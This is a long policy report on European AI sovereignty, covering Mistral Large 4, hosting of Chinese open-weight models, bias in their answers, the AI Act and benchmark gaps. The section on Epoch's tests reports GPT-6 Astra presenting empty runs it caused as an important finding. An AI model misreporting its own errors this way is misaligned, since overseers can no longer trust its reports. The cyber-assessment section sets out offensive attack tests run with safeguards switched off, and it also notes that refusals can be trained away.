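*Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports that, three days after the launch, Mensch said Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months. The final version of Large 4, released at the end of October, scored less than half as many points as the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index. Large 4 is a big improvement on Large 3, but Mistral's budget does not make Mensch's forecast likely.

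Public money would not narrow the gap with the United States much. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) compares the €655 million that the French government announced for AI in June with hundreds of billions in the United States. Only 20 per cent of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5.2 per cent in Romania, and helping the others to start may raise productivity more per euro than training a model. Mistral also cannot rely on its customers' patriotism. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's model with Chinese ones on European servers and halved its costs.

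This is a strong argument that Europe will not lead soon, but a weaker argument that it should stop trying. Mensch's case rests partly on having a model that nobody else can withdraw, and Large 4 already meets that need. The cost does threaten the next version, though. If Mistral ran out of money, European users would still have Large 4, but it would fall behind as other models improved.

### American investors, clouds and chips

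Mistral markets itself as independent, but some of its backers and suppliers are American. Franzen names Marc Andreessen, the Californian venture capitalist, as an investor. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, reports that Mistral still depends to some extent on American chips and cloud computing, and recently expanded its partnership with Microsoft, a deal that dates from July. Microsoft now also sells Mistral's Large 4 through Foundry, its service for renting models.

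These ties carry different risks. An American fund that owns part of a French company can vote and press for a sale, but the company still answers to French courts. The danger is a sale to an American buyer, which would bring Mistral under American law. However, France can block foreign takeovers in sensitive industries, and Mistral has a large European shareholder in ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in its previous round and took a seat on its strategic committee.

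Foundry is mostly a sales channel. If Washington ordered Microsoft to stop selling Large 4 in Europe, the firms that buy it there would lose the service, as Anthropic's customers did in June. They could then go to Mistral directly or run the weights themselves, which Anthropic's customers could not do. Switching would take time, and a firm that had not prepared would still face a few weeks of disruption.

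Nolan reports that around 40 per cent of Mistral's revenue comes from the United States and other places outside Europe, and that Mensch is careful to present Mistral as a global company. Mistral needs those sales to pay for its next model. But a company that would lose much of its income by defying Washington may well give way, even if no American law binds it.

Chips are the hardest constraint. An American export ban would leave Mistral's existing processors running but stop the sixfold expansion. Europe would therefore keep Large 4, but Washington could probably prevent Mistral from building a Large 5 that kept pace with the frontier.

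### A Chinese technique in the flagship

Large 4 also uses a technique developed in China. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each new token it normally processes all the earlier ones, a step called attention. On a long document this takes a great deal of computation. DeepSeek developed a sparse version, in which a small component that needs little computation scores the earlier tokens and the model then attends only to the highest-scoring ones. Raschka lists a modified form of DeepSeek Sparse Attention in Large 4. It selects 2,048 tokens, or about one in 500 when the million-token window is full. Mistral's changes include reusing one layer's selection in later layers.

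Mistral's use of a published Chinese method does not make its flagship model Chinese in any sense that affects users. Mistral trained the weights from scratch, and using the method does not send data to Hangzhou or let anyone there shut the model off. Moonshot, Zhipu and Tencent also use the method in their latest models.

Mistral could build a trillion-parameter model with 3,800 processors partly because DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had found a way to use less computing power and published it. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, Mistral would have to find more such savings itself, with a much smaller budget than the American labs have. Mensch's remark about depending on other people's openness also applies to his own company.

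### What a model in second place is worth

Huxiu's comparison of Mistral to Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, fits the company's position better than talk of catching up. In the 1990s the American system, GPS, was free and worked everywhere, but Europe still built its own. Critics called Galileo a waste. Supporters pointed out that the Pentagon controlled GPS and, until 2000, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Galileo came late and over budget, and it failed for several days in 2019, but it lets Europe refuse terms that it would once have had to accept.

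A second-best model can also save money for firms that never use it. In the earlier law firm example, the maker of the best model could charge up to €40 per contract. If the next best model were a European one that saved the firm €85 instead of €70, at the same cost of €10, that maximum would fall to €25. But a Chinese open-weight model can lower the price in the same way, and at present does so more effectively, so Europe would gain little on price alone from having its own. A European model would be worth having if China stopped releasing weights, or for buyers such as defence ministries that cannot accept a Chinese model at any price.

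Unlike a Galileo satellite, which works for ten years or more, a frontier model falls behind within months. Europe would therefore have to pay for this insurance again with every generation, and the cost is rising.

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests a cheaper policy it calls "AI latency". The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where some states have no bomb but could build one quickly. Europe would give up on the frontier but keep the industry, institutions and people it needs to build a "good enough" model fast in a crisis. This would fit European budgets better than a race. But no new processors would arrive during a crisis with Washington, so Europe would need to have them beforehand. Its specialists would also have to keep training large models, since this is largely a craft and they can't practise it any other way. A government that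 took latency seriously would therefore probably end up paying for something close to Mistral.

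## The case for open-weight models on European servers

Paying for something close to Mistral makes sense only if Europe has to train its own models, and many European companies think it doesn't have to. They think a firm controls a model once it has the weights and runs them on machines in Europe, and that it hardly matters whether the model's developers work in Paris or Beijing. Washington's order worked in June because Anthropic runs Claude itself and could turn it off. Nobody in China runs the copy of Qwen in a German data centre, so nobody there could turn it off in that way.

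Published weights also give the buyer a choice of hosts. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) reports that the French cloud companies OVHcloud and Scaleway and their German rival IONOS all offer the same Alibaba model, Qwen 3.5. A customer unhappy with one host can move to another and keep the same model, prompts and tests. A customer of Claude can choose only between Anthropic and the clouds it has licensed, and the June order applied to all of them.

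### Ecosia changes supplier twice

Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that gives all its profits to climate projects, acted on this view in May 2026 by switching from OpenAI to Mistral. In *Our AI just got even better*, it told users that it wanted European technology "not subject to political whims". It added that the new model used less energy, that no third party would store their queries, and that Ecosia might later be able to run its AI on its own machines.

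Five months later Ecosia left Mistral as well. It now gets Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi through Melious, a German platform. Ecosia's founder and chief executive, Christian Kroll, said the change had roughly halved costs and improved quality (TechNode, *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

Kroll explained the decision in an interview that Politico published on October 6. *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장* (송, 2026) reports that he was disappointed with the quality of Mistral's models and put them a year behind the competition. Mistral's servers were often overloaded, and Kroll said Ecosia had been too big a customer for the company. He also doubted that France's reliance on nuclear power fitted Ecosia's environmental goals, and argued that Mistral is not truly sovereign because it depends on foreign investors, including Samsung and Nvidia.

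Kroll's complaint about quality covers only part of Mistral's range. Ecosia's help page listed Mistral Small 3.2 for search summaries and Mistral Small 4 for chat, so Kroll was judging two small models. Mistral released Large 4 on the day the interview appeared, a day after its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, urged customers to try the new model and offered them early access.

Nobody outside Ecosia can check the claim that its costs halved, because Politico published no starting price, benchmark or bill. The claim is plausible for some Chinese models and less so for others. The testing company Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its index at $1.13 for the preview of Large 4, about $2 each for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and $0.27 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored slightly higher than Large 4. Mistral's small models presumably cost less than Large 4, so Ecosia probably saved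 money either by sending most of its queries to small Chinese models or because Melious charges less for hosting.

Kroll's other reasons are mostly objections to Mistral as a host. Mistral publishes the weights of its Small models, so Ecosia could have moved those models to a company with more servers or a different power supply. Melious says its infrastructure partners use low-carbon energy and that it offsets the remaining emissions, but "low-carbon" usually includes nuclear power.

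Alcolea (2026), in *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral*, finds it striking that a company built on independence from non-European technology would turn to Chinese models. The choice is consistent if sovereignty means being free to leave a supplier. Alibaba's shareholders have no say over a copy of Qwen on a European server, and Mistral's investors have none over a downloaded copy of Mistral Small, so foreign investment in Mistral is not a reason to prefer the Chinese weights.

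Melious, a start-up that four founders set up in the summer of 2025, holds the weights of the models Ecosia uses. It offers more than 60 open-weight models on other companies' machines in eight EU countries. Ecosia therefore still depends on a young supplier, but it could replace Melious without giving up the models.

Kroll thinks other Europeans should do the same. *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型* (杨, 2026) reports his view that Europe missed the first phase of AI but can now build on ever stronger open models without spending billions on training.

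### Mistral offers a Chinese model

Before Ecosia left, Mistral had already begun selling the kind of service Ecosia wanted. On August 11, Mistral announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* that it would host other makers' open models alongside its own, starting with GLM-5.2. Customers can choose whether processing takes place in Europe or the United States, and GLM comes with the same regional controls and service commitments as Mistral's models.

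The attraction is mostly practical. Kitson (2026) explains in *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* that a customer could use Mistral's models for general work and GLM for complex coding without a separate cloud provider, software connection and compliance check for each. Amazon's Bedrock offers much the same convenience, but through an American company.

Mistral also has computing capacity to sell. It wants 200 megawatts in Europe by the end of 2027 and up to 1 gigawatt by the end of 2030. Customers who rent that capacity to run GLM pay Mistral, just as users of Large 4 do. LeMagIT's *IA : « Les modèles chinois s'affirment comme des alternatives »* (2026) noted in September that Chinese models had won over even France's sovereign suppliers and influenced Mistral's strategy.

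Mistral's hosting of GLM is in some tension with Mensch's October essay, which warned that dependence on other people's openness is still dependence. He could reply that Mistral's customers can use GLM today and still have a European model to fall back on if Zhipu stops publishing its models. The harder problem is that any competitor can host GLM too, which will push the price towards the cost of running it and leave thin margins. Mensch told French lawmakers in May that Europe could not rebuild its cloud industry on thin margins.

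### Weights as a fallback

Downloaded weights can also serve as insurance for firms that keep buying American models. Woodward and Rogoyski include them as a hedge in a strategy for states that have no frontier lab. These governments would also negotiate guarantees of access with Washington, keep enough computing at home to run models for public services and critical infrastructure, and pool resources with their neighbours. They would train specialists and keep up ordinary cyber security, since most attacks still exploit unpatched software and default passwords.

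Adapting open-weight models and running them on domestic servers costs little compared with building a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars for the domestic computing, a few million to adapt each model to a national language, and tens of millions a year for testing and skills.

They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight model in a domestic data centre. They recommend storing the weights and regularly rehearsing the switch, so that a withdrawal like the one in June would "degrade capability rather than remove it".

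Only the United States and China count as producer states, so taken literally this means one American supplier and one Chinese supplier. A European bank is unlikely to send client records to a service in China. Such a firm would have to use the downloaded weights as both its second supplier and its fallback, so it matters more that they are good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing model "a floor, not parity", and worry most about cyber defence, where the attackers may have a better one.

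*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposed a policy of "AI latency" a month before the suspension. Europe would store weights and also keep the means to build a substitute quickly, much as Japan has the means to build a nuclear weapon.

Ward-Jackson and McBride would start with a coalition of willing countries, since waiting for all of Europe to agree has failed before. Each country would need a base of its own, such as Mistral in France or the Sovereign Tech Agency, which is good at maintaining open software, in Germany. The proposal has five elements:

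- A permanent lab would distil and adapt the leading open-weight models, as Singapore's SEA-LION programme does with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.
- The countries would share datasets and computing power.
- They would train people for every stage of making a model, from preparing data to safety testing.
- Governments would buy some open-source AI and practise changing from one model to another.
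- The coalition would agree in advance what counts as a crisis, in the manner of NATO's Article 5, so that a sudden export ban would start the building at once.

The June suspension cut off Anthropic's model for 19 days, from June 12 to July 1. Mistral needed roughly two months for the final training run of Large 4, so an emergency programme begun on the first day would still have been training its model when access returned. A ministry that had stored open weights and rehearsed the switch to them could have kept working. The capacity to build models becomes valuable if a cut-off lasts a year or the Chinese labs stop publishing their weights.

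### What a download leaves out

No one can take back weights a firm has downloaded, but the maker can withhold the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might change its policy if, for example, someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. The downloaded version would then fall behind newer models. Kroll moved Ecosia off Mistral partly because he thought its models were a year behind. By that standard, a Qwen model with no successor would become unacceptable to Ecosia within about a year.

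Firms can download weights from American companies as well as Chinese ones. Nvidia and Amazon publish them, and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that Meta is doing so again. But all seven open models that scored above Large 4 in early October were Chinese, so for now a firm that switched to American weights would usually give up some quality.

A firm that runs an open-weight model itself also pays for the hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At $5 per processor-hour, that comes to about $2.8 million a year, however much the firm uses the model. Eight processors, enough for Large 4, would cost about $350,000 a year. A host can share the machines among many customers, which explains why a company like Ecosia rents.

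Somebody also has to test each new version and limit what it can do. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and recommends setting explicit limits. British and American government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. With a closed model, the lab does part of this work by filtering requests and monitoring for abuse. A firm that runs Kimi itself has to restrict the model's access to passwords and networks and watch for problems.

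### Answers that follow Beijing's line

Running a Chinese model in Europe keeps the data in Europe but doesn't change what the model learned in China. Between October 23 and 31, Mendès France questioned models offered by European companies and public bodies on subjects sensitive for Beijing, such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan. The questions were mainly in French, English and Chinese, and the models gave 4,409 answers.

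| Model | What the count covers | Chinese | English | French or Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, on Mistral's service | Propaganda or refusal | 64% | 47% | – |
| Qwen 3.5, on OVHcloud | Official line or refusal | – | 77% | 44% (French) |
| Mistral Medium | Denial of camps in Xinjiang | 69 of 70 | None | None (French) |
| Amália, the Portuguese state's model | "No" to questions on the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the 1989 shootings | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 (Portuguese) |
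| EuroLLM, on which Amália is built | The same questions as Amália | None of 12 | None of 12 | None of 12 (Portuguese) |

Overall, Qwen gave the official line or refused in about two-thirds of its answers. Asked about June 4, 1989, it replied that this was "a normal date in the calendar". The questions were chosen because they are sensitive, so these rates don't measure how often Qwen gets an invoice wrong. The rows also count different things, so they can't be used to rank the models.

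Buying from a European maker does not give complete protection. Mistral Medium denied the camps only in Chinese, which probably reflects the Chinese text in its training data. Large 4 refused, in Chinese, to write a tribute to the victims of Tiananmen, and sometimes cited Chinese law.

The bias is easier to trace in Amália because the model it was built from, EuroLLM, is known. EuroLLM never answered "no" to these questions, while Amália did so 26 times out of 36, so the bias came in after EuroLLM. The likely source is Amália's safety data, some of which its developers had generated with DeepSeek, using a tool from Alibaba to sort it. AI latency carries the same risk, since Ward-Jackson and McBride's flagship lab would make its models by distilling leading open-weight ones, most of which are now Chinese. The lab would have to check each model for inherited bias.

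How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Ecosia answers questions from the public, so it would be a serious fault if its model denied the camps in Xinjiang. Revolut, the London-based online bank, uses GLM on its own servers to write software, where the subject rarely comes up. But the security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that 27 per cent of DeepSeek's code was unsafe when the request mentioned Tibet, against 19 per cent when it didn't. Few banking requests mention Tibet, but a bank can't know what other words might have the same effect.

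Hosts can mitigate this problem. The Swiss company Infomaniak, whose assistant runs partly on Qwen, told Mendès France that it adds instructions and filters and checks answers against sources such as Wikipedia. Mendès France tried a few questions on the assistant and got correct answers. None of the hosts Mendès France checked warned customers about the problem.

American politicians have taken more interest. In April two committees of the House of Representatives sent letters questioning Airbnb, whose customer service runs on Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which has a model based on Kimi. DoorDash, the food delivery company, received a similar letter in July. In September, Mendès France adds, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, withdrew a search tool on the day internet users pointed out that it was built on Qwen.

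The US government was also reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July. A firm that rents a model could adapt to such limits quickly, as Ecosia's two changes within five months suggest. A firm that has trained Qwen on its own data and built products around the resulting model would need longer.

Even a narrow rule could affect European firms. If the US government barred Chinese models from federal contract work, a European manufacturer with such contracts would have to keep them out of that work, even if it ran them in Munich.

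Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter that the Little Tech Association, a group of smaller technology companies, sent to Washington in July on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. The association accepted stricter rules in government and critical infrastructure for models that a company under an adversary's jurisdiction controls or operates. It opposed them for public weights hosted in the United States, unless the foreign company keeps control, has remote access or can see the data. The whole case for European hosting rests on this distinction. Hosting models in Europe protects well against spying and remote shutdown, but it doesn't address bias in the weights.

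### Who answers for safety under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name has the main duties. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, uploading the weights to a public download site is one way of putting a model on the market. Moonshot is therefore responsible for Kimi, even when a European firm runs it. Similarly, a company that only hosts GLM under Zhipu's brand doesn't take over Zhipu's duties. An open licence frees a developer from some paperwork, unless the model carries systemic risk.

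A firm that modifies a model can legally become its maker. The guidelines suggest a threshold for the modification of one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate that figure, and the model carries systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If an Nvidia H100 processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, reaching that threshold would take about 2.3 million processor-hours and cost almost $12 million at $5 an hour.

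A bank that tunes Qwen on its own documents will use a tiny fraction of the computation needed to reach the threshold, and so will someone who trains away a model's refusals. The threshold works as a measure of how much a company has added to a model, but it is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model has become. A company could remove all of Kimi's safety training without having to assess the new version's risks as a model maker would.

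The firm is still responsible for how it uses the model. If a bank relies on AI to decide who gets a loan, the Act treats that use as high-risk and puts duties on the application, whichever model it runs on. The bank will need to explain how its system works and how well it performs. That is harder if the model's maker has no European office and doesn't reply to questions.

Enforcement is the weak point of this case. The Act lets the Commission order a maker to withdraw or recall a model, and Anthropic could obey such an order as quickly as it obeyed Washington in June. Moonshot could take down its download page, but the copies on European servers would keep running. The AI Office could not shut them off, just as Washington and Beijing cannot, and European authorities would have to deal with hosts and users one by one.

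## How far European and open-weight models trail the frontier

A firm that runs a model on its own servers controls its copy, but it usually gets a weaker model than it could have rented. Researchers disagree about how much weaker it is, and buyers about how much that matters.

### Claims about the gap

Open-weight models have moved closer to the frontier, though not steadily. Mozilla puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind the best American ones, at far lower prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Cloutier and colleagues compared models on four tests per period, with the best result of each period set at 100. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. In between, a Mistral release in December 2023 seemed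 to bring open models close to GPT-4, but OpenAI then moved ahead again with two new versions.

Mistral compares its Large 4 mainly with other open models. At launch, it called the model competitive with the strongest of them and well ahead of any other open-weight model from the United States or Europe.

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects closed labs to dominate at least one technical area, perhaps by training continuously on user feedback. He also expects open models to win a growing share of repetitive automation, and thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

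Other writers focus less on the size of the gap than on which tasks need the best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, no better for most purposes than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks already "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". Their test, GDPx, therefore covers only eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity, and deliberately excludes government and real estate.

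### How researchers measure it

The most common measure of the gap is the difference in points on an index that combines many tests. Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index from four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The tests are mostly text and in English, and the company measures other languages separately. A Slovenian insurer therefore learns little from the index about how well a model handles claims written in Slovenian. Each index has its own scale, so points on one can't be compared with points on another.

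A second measure is time. Raschka counts how many days before an open model's weights became public a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Other flagship open models ranged from 71 days behind at release (Meta's Llama 3.1) to 175 (Amazon's Ergo). The method probably understates the closed labs' lead, since they may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

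The gap can also be measured by how much work each model can do, which a lag in months does not show. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index on which a model's work is at least as good as the professional's. That share was 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 2.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

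Those results give a rough idea of what half a year can mean. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when Zhipu released it on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. If GLM-5.2 did as well as GPT-5.2 on freelance projects, it could have finished about one in forty to a professional standard, against one in six for Fable 5, which came out a week before GLM-5.2. This is only an inference, because a model can match another on general tests and still do better or worse on long projects.

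### Scores in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In its November 11 newsletter, it reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied a few days later. Epoch AI also found that between January and May 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

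| Index | Best American model | Best Chinese open-weight model | Best European model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Fable 5.2: 174 (November 11) | – | – |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 5 | Fable 5.2: 65 (November 11) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: about 46 (December 4, estimated) | Mistral Large 4 preview: 25 (October 28) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, previous version | Opus 5.5: 58 (October 23) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 (October 23) | Mistral Large 4 preview: 38 (October 9) |
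| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Fable 5.2: 368 (December 3) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 (December 3) | – |

The dates matter because a model's score on Epoch's index can change even when the model doesn't. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 166 on October 23.

Scores on the Artificial Analysis index moved much more. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported on October 23 that the Chinese model scored 55, behind only Opus 5.5 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, the first based mostly on private datasets. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, reports that twelve models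 with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points on the new version, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

One explanation is that the makers of open models train them for public tests. The practice is not limited to open models, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares it to teaching a high school student to the SAT. Another possible explanation is that the new version contains more of the work that closed models do well. In either case, the new version is probably the better guide for a buyer, because its tasks, like the buyer's own, are not on the public internet.

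The gap on the new version also changed quickly. On October 27, the best open-weight model was 26 points behind the best closed model. A week later, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights cut the gap to about 12 points. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still reported a gap of 11 to 12 points to "top closed models" on December 4. That figure is consistent with a comparison to Opus 5.5, which would put Kimi at about 46. But Fable 5.2 had reached 65 by then, so Kimi was about 19 points behind the best model.

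Mistral Large 4 is further behind. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it was the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from Xiaomi, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Its score fell from 38 to 25 on version 5, 33 points below Opus 5.5 and level with Meta's open-weight Muse Spark Open. That tie seems inconsistent with Mistral's claim to be well ahead of every American open-weight model.

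Mistral's Large 4 was an estimated six months or more behind closed models when Mistral published its weights on October 29. The estimate relies on Kimi K3, which outscored Large 4 in October. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights around July 27, so closed models had reached its level by late April. The estimate mixes two Artificial Analysis indices and may be off by some weeks. It is shorter than the one-year lag that Ecosia's founder attributed to Mistral's small models.

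Large 4 is also much cheaper. Maier gives its price as $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, against $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. Mistral trained it on data in more than 160 languages, including all the EU's official languages, but an index based on English tests does not measure performance in other languages.

### The government assessment of Kimi K3

Governments have measured the gap most closely in cybersecurity. The British and American institutes UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model, and updated it in August. They ran two main tests. The first gave a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measured how far it could get in turning each into a working attack. The second was a simulated company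 network with about twenty machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and takes a human expert about 20 hours.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, but much worse than the leading American models. On the browser test, it scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The Decoder reports an average of 76 per cent for the American leaders. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times.

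The institutes call the results preliminary. They used few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on the browser test alone. The simulated network had no defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so success there does not prove that the model could break into a well-protected company. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, which the versions on sale keep, to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

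Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills vary. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. In July, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported a British analysis that found the gap had shrunk this year. By October, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. The institutes and Epoch use different tests, so the rise from four months to six or seven does not prove that open models have fallen further behind.

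### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Even an accurate index score may not predict how useful a model is in a particular office. Epoch AI tested this on its own work. In October Hong and colleagues gave six models tasks such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent.

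*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors to those models, which roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. On Epoch's tasks, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, the same as its predecessor, even though it scored about five points higher on the index.

The ranking is different on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks written with specialist firms. Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering, and they call Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. A law firm and a software company could reasonably choose different models based on these results. Likewise, a European or Chinese model that is 20 points behind on an index may be almost as good as the leader at one firm's work and useless at another's.

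None of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task in November. The October round shows why a score of 65 per cent overstates a model's usefulness. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It reported these empty runs as an important finding about the models. A person has to find and fix such mistakes. If someone must check the work of both the best model and a weaker one line by line, the best model saves some time but does not replace that person.

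The practical gap is widest when one model meets the standard for a task and the other does not. Hong and colleagues had to drop a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. A firm using a model three months behind might still be drawing those charts by hand, but perhaps only for another three months.

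### Why small differences grow in long tasks

AI agents now do work that takes many steps, such as reading a file, changing a program, running it and correcting the result. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 97 per cent, and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the task. The better model would complete a 50-step task about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and the other about 22 per cent (0.97⁵⁰).

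| Steps in the task | 99% right per step | 97% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% |

Sorting letters is different because each letter is a separate task. Out of 10,000 letters, the better model sends 100 to the wrong department and the weaker one sends 300. A clerk who needs a minute for each of the extra 200 can correct them in less than half a working day.

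The simulated network in the Kimi K3 assessment shows the same effect. If its 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished once in ten attempts would have a success rate of about 93 per cent per step, and one that finished six or seven times would have a rate between 98 and 99 per cent. A difference of five or six percentage points per step would therefore be enough to turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and ten attempts is a small sample.

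Real agents can also notice and repair some of their mistakes. If the weaker model, or a person checking its work, caught two errors in three, its effective success rate per step would rise from 97 to 99 per cent and the disadvantage would disappear. A firm can also run the weaker model several times. On the 50-step task it would need between four and five attempts on average per success, against fewer than two for the better model. At Mistral's prices that may still be cheaper, but only if the firm can tell which attempt worked. This is easier for code, which a programmer can test automatically, than for legal opinions on a contract, which a lawyer has to read one by one.

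### Work for which the gap is decisive

Having the best model matters a great deal for long tasks whose mistakes are hard to spot, such as a large software change without good tests, a scientific analysis or the review of thousands of documents before a trial. It also matters in trading and litigation, where a firm using a model that was good enough last spring may lose to a rival with a newer one.

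The gap hardly matters for routine work, and the frontier model can even be the worse product. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, and took more than four minutes to begin its answer. At those settings it is too slow and expensive for answering customers or sorting their letters. O'Shei recommends sending a task to such a model only when faster and cheaper ones fail.

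Cyber defence is the hardest case for Europe because an adequate model may not be enough against attackers with a better one. The American models are nominally far ahead, but their public versions refuse some security work that the European model Large 4 will do. A bank that cannot get an American model with the safeguards lifted may therefore do better on some defensive tasks with Large 4, even though it is at least six months behind overall.

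## How firms weigh capability against jurisdiction

A bank that picks Large 4 for security work has compared two models on one task and chosen the one that will do the task. Most firms choose more casually. In Germany, where most of the detailed surveys come from, nearly every firm says it would like to use German AI, but three in four of those that use AI have ChatGPT.

### What firms say about their dependence

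The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, surveyed 5,600 German firms in July 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic switched off its two models. European Cloud summarises the results, which Clemens Fuest, Jonas Hennrich and Klaus Wohlrabe published as *Abhängig, aber gelassen?* ("Dependent but relaxed?"). Of the firms surveyed, 88 per cent use American cloud services, software or AI, and 31 per cent call themselves strongly dependent on American suppliers. Only 32 per cent consider their dependence very risky. Among firms aware of the risks, 42 per cent plan to do nothing about them, and those that act mostly take cheap steps, such as moving to a European or open-source product.

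The 88 per cent figure counts a joinery with a few Microsoft licences the same as a software company whose product runs on Claude, so it is a poor measure of dependence on AI in particular. *Digital Sovereignty*, a report by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, covers AI separately. It draws on a September 2025 survey of about 1,100 firms in manufacturing and the "information economy", which covers IT, media and knowledge-intensive services. More than a third of the information firms and about a quarter of the manufacturers felt highly dependent on non-European suppliers of generative AI. Both shares had risen by six percentage points since 2024. For ordinary software the shares were higher, at 47 and 31 per cent.

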